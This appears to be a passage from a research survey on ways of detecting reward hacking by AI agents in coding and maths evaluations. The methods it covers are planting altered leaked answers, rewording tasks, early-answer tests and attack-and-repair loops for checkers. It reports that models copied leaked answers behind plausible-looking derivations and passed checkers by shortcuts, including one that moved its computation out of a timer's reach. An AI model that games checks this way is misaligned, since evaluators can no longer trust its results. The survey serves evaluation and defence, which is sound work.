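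Such lists appeared in the answers of GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. None appeared in answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. GPT-5 mini produced 0, 32 and 84 lists at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the puzzles. In some answers, the list was written to look like a rule. In a training experiment, rewarding answers that passed the ordinary check led a model to adopt the shortcut, while rewarding those that passed the renamed check prevented it. All this evidence comes from one type of puzzle.

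Evaluators can also alter the task and run the model again. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and restructured faulty Java code without changing what it did. On an older collection of bugs, the success rates of seven models fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 16.0% (Llama 3.1). The drops were generally smaller on newer bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The drops also correlated with how predictable the original code was to the models, another sign of memorisation. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

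A lower score on a reworded task doesn't by itself prove that a model was relying on recall, because the new wording can make the task harder. *GSM-SEM* (2026) found that rewording maths problems sometimes added a step, for example by giving the percentage left instead of the amount left. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names in documents with invented ones. All nine models did worse on questions whose answers changed as a result. On questions whose answers stayed the same, the effect ranged from a 6-point drop to a 1.5-point gain.

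The lack of a drop in success doesn't rule out recall either. *Reveree* (2026) renamed and paraphrased security challenges that models had already solved. On the picoCTF benchmark, success changed by at most five percentage points, yet models could recall some of its answers from the descriptions alone. A paraphrase may still contain enough detail for a model to recall the answer.

### Changing the leaked answer

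Altering the leaked answer gives much stronger evidence. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on maths problems that included the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy it while writing plausible derivations. To detect the copying, the researchers replaced the number with a wrong answer and checked whether the model then failed.

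In an especially clear version of this test, the evaluator leaves the later commit in the leap-year task's history but changes 400 to 500 in the maintainers' rule, a mistake that the four visible tests don't catch. An honest agent has almost no reason to write 500, so if the number appears in a submission, the agent almost certainly copied it. A text search is enough to find it.

If the number doesn't appear, the agent may have ignored the commit, or read it and corrected the mistake. The alteration also has to be plausible. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) planted random strings and absurd claims in text that one model passed to another. The second model never repeated them, even when it could see them. A test that measured how changes to the hidden text affected the likelihood of the second model's output did detect the influence.

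### How early can a model already pass?

Wang and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't require changing the answer. They stop a model partway through its written reasoning, make it answer immediately and measure how often the answer earns the reward. They repeat this at several points and compute the area under the curve, which is roughly the average success rate.

Suppose an honest model's forced answers are right 0%, 0%, 20%, 60% and 100% of the time after successive fifths of its reasoning, an average of 36%. A model that copied the answer might score 90% after the first fifth and 100% after that, an average of 98%. In one maths experiment, this method, called TRACE (unrelated to the benchmark of that name), detected shortcuts with an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a model judge that read the reasoning. In a coding experiment, TRACE scored 0.6 and the judge scored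 below 0.1.

The original method needs a way to score the early answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) removes that need by comparing them with the model's own final answer, and detected when a prompt had supplied the answer. Neither method shows where an early answer came from. A model may know the answer early because the problem is easy, it has seen the problem before, or the prompt leaks the answer. The Gregorian rule is so familiar that the agent behind A could probably write it immediately. A late answer doesn't prove honesty either, because some shortcuts take work. Wang and colleagues also expect penalising early answers in training to teach models to delay the shortcut.

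The tests therefore support different conclusions:

| Test | What a positive result proves | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The submission breaks a relation that must hold | The submission is wrong | It may be wrong in a consistent way |
| Success falls on a reworded task | The original wording helped | The model may recall the answer despite the new wording |
| The submission contains the altered answer | The agent almost certainly used the leak | The agent may have used the leak and corrected it |
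| The model can pass early in its reasoning | It didn't need most of the written derivation | The shortcut itself may take many steps |

### Attacking the checker and repairing it

The fourth design is to search for shortcuts before ordinary solvers find them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, had three models attack 1,860 command-line tasks without access to the checkers' code. The models passed 409 of them (22%) by a shortcut. On Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, 47 of 89 tasks were vulnerable. The models were told to cheat, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat in normal use.

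They then tried to repair vulnerable tasks automatically. First, they moved the checker to a separate environment that receives only specified files from the agent. Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair followed:

1. An attacking model reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A second model repairs the weakness by changing the checker, the agent's environment or the list of files that the checker receives.
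3. A reviewer makes sure that the repair hasn't weakened or changed the task's requirements.
4. The repaired checker must accept a collection of known legitimate solutions.
5. A new agent must be able to solve the task without seeing the checker or a reference solution.

A repair that fails any of the last three steps goes back for revision. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a new one because it depended on a file that the checker no longer received.

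The researchers made the repairs with relatively weak models and tested the results against stronger ones. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt before and after the repairs.

| Tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without the checker's code | Attacks with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| SETA, generated command-line tasks (155) | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |
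| KernelBench, faster programs for graphics chips (53) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |

The repairs stopped most attacks by agents that couldn't see the checker's code, but an informed attacker still usually succeeded. On one KernelBench task, a program computed a correct result once and reused it whenever the timer ran. The repair gave the program new inputs for each timed run. The loop of attacks and repairs then ended because its own attacker found nothing more, but Opus 5 later passed by moving the calculation to a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

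The success rate of honest attempts usually fell only slightly. The largest drop was on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of the lost passes may have used shortcuts, since nobody checked the "honest" attempts for them. The review, the known solutions and the new solver helped prevent larger losses. Without these safeguards, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench would have fallen to 71.2%.

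This design still relies on a model judge's opinion of whether each successful attack is a hack or a real solution, though people who reviewed the first 49 vulnerable tasks in the audit found no false positives. In the leap-year task, the loop could stop B and D by repairing the tests. If the judge also counted C as a hack, the repairing model would have to remove the later commit from the agent's environment.

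### Comparing and combining the designs

The reported costs cover different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide.

| Design | What it misses | Reported cost | Could a solver notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a shortcut | Shortcuts that nobody planted | About $2,500 for 2,225 runs | Yes, and avoiding the plant hides the tendency to cheat |
| Remove shortcuts | Memorised answers, unknown leaks and weak tests | 404 engineer-hours for 731 tasks, mostly to review and repair faulty ones | Yes, but noticing doesn't restore the missing answer |
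| Run altered copies | Recall that survives the change, and leaks that the agent corrects | Usually at least one more run per task | Less easily, if the alteration is plausible |
| Attack and repair the checker | Attacks that the search doesn't find | $1.45 to $4.42 per task for model use | Yes, and knowledge of the checker helps an attacker |

Evaluators can combine these designs to get more information from a single attempt. In the leap-year task, they could change 400 to 500 in the later commit and also log every access to it:

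| | Submission uses 400 | Submission uses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged access to the commit | The agent saw the fix but did not copy the altered number | The agent almost certainly copied the fix |
| No logged access | The agent worked out the rule or remembered it | The agent probably reached the commit by a route that the log doesn't cover |

The last case would reveal a gap in the log, which planting alone can't do.
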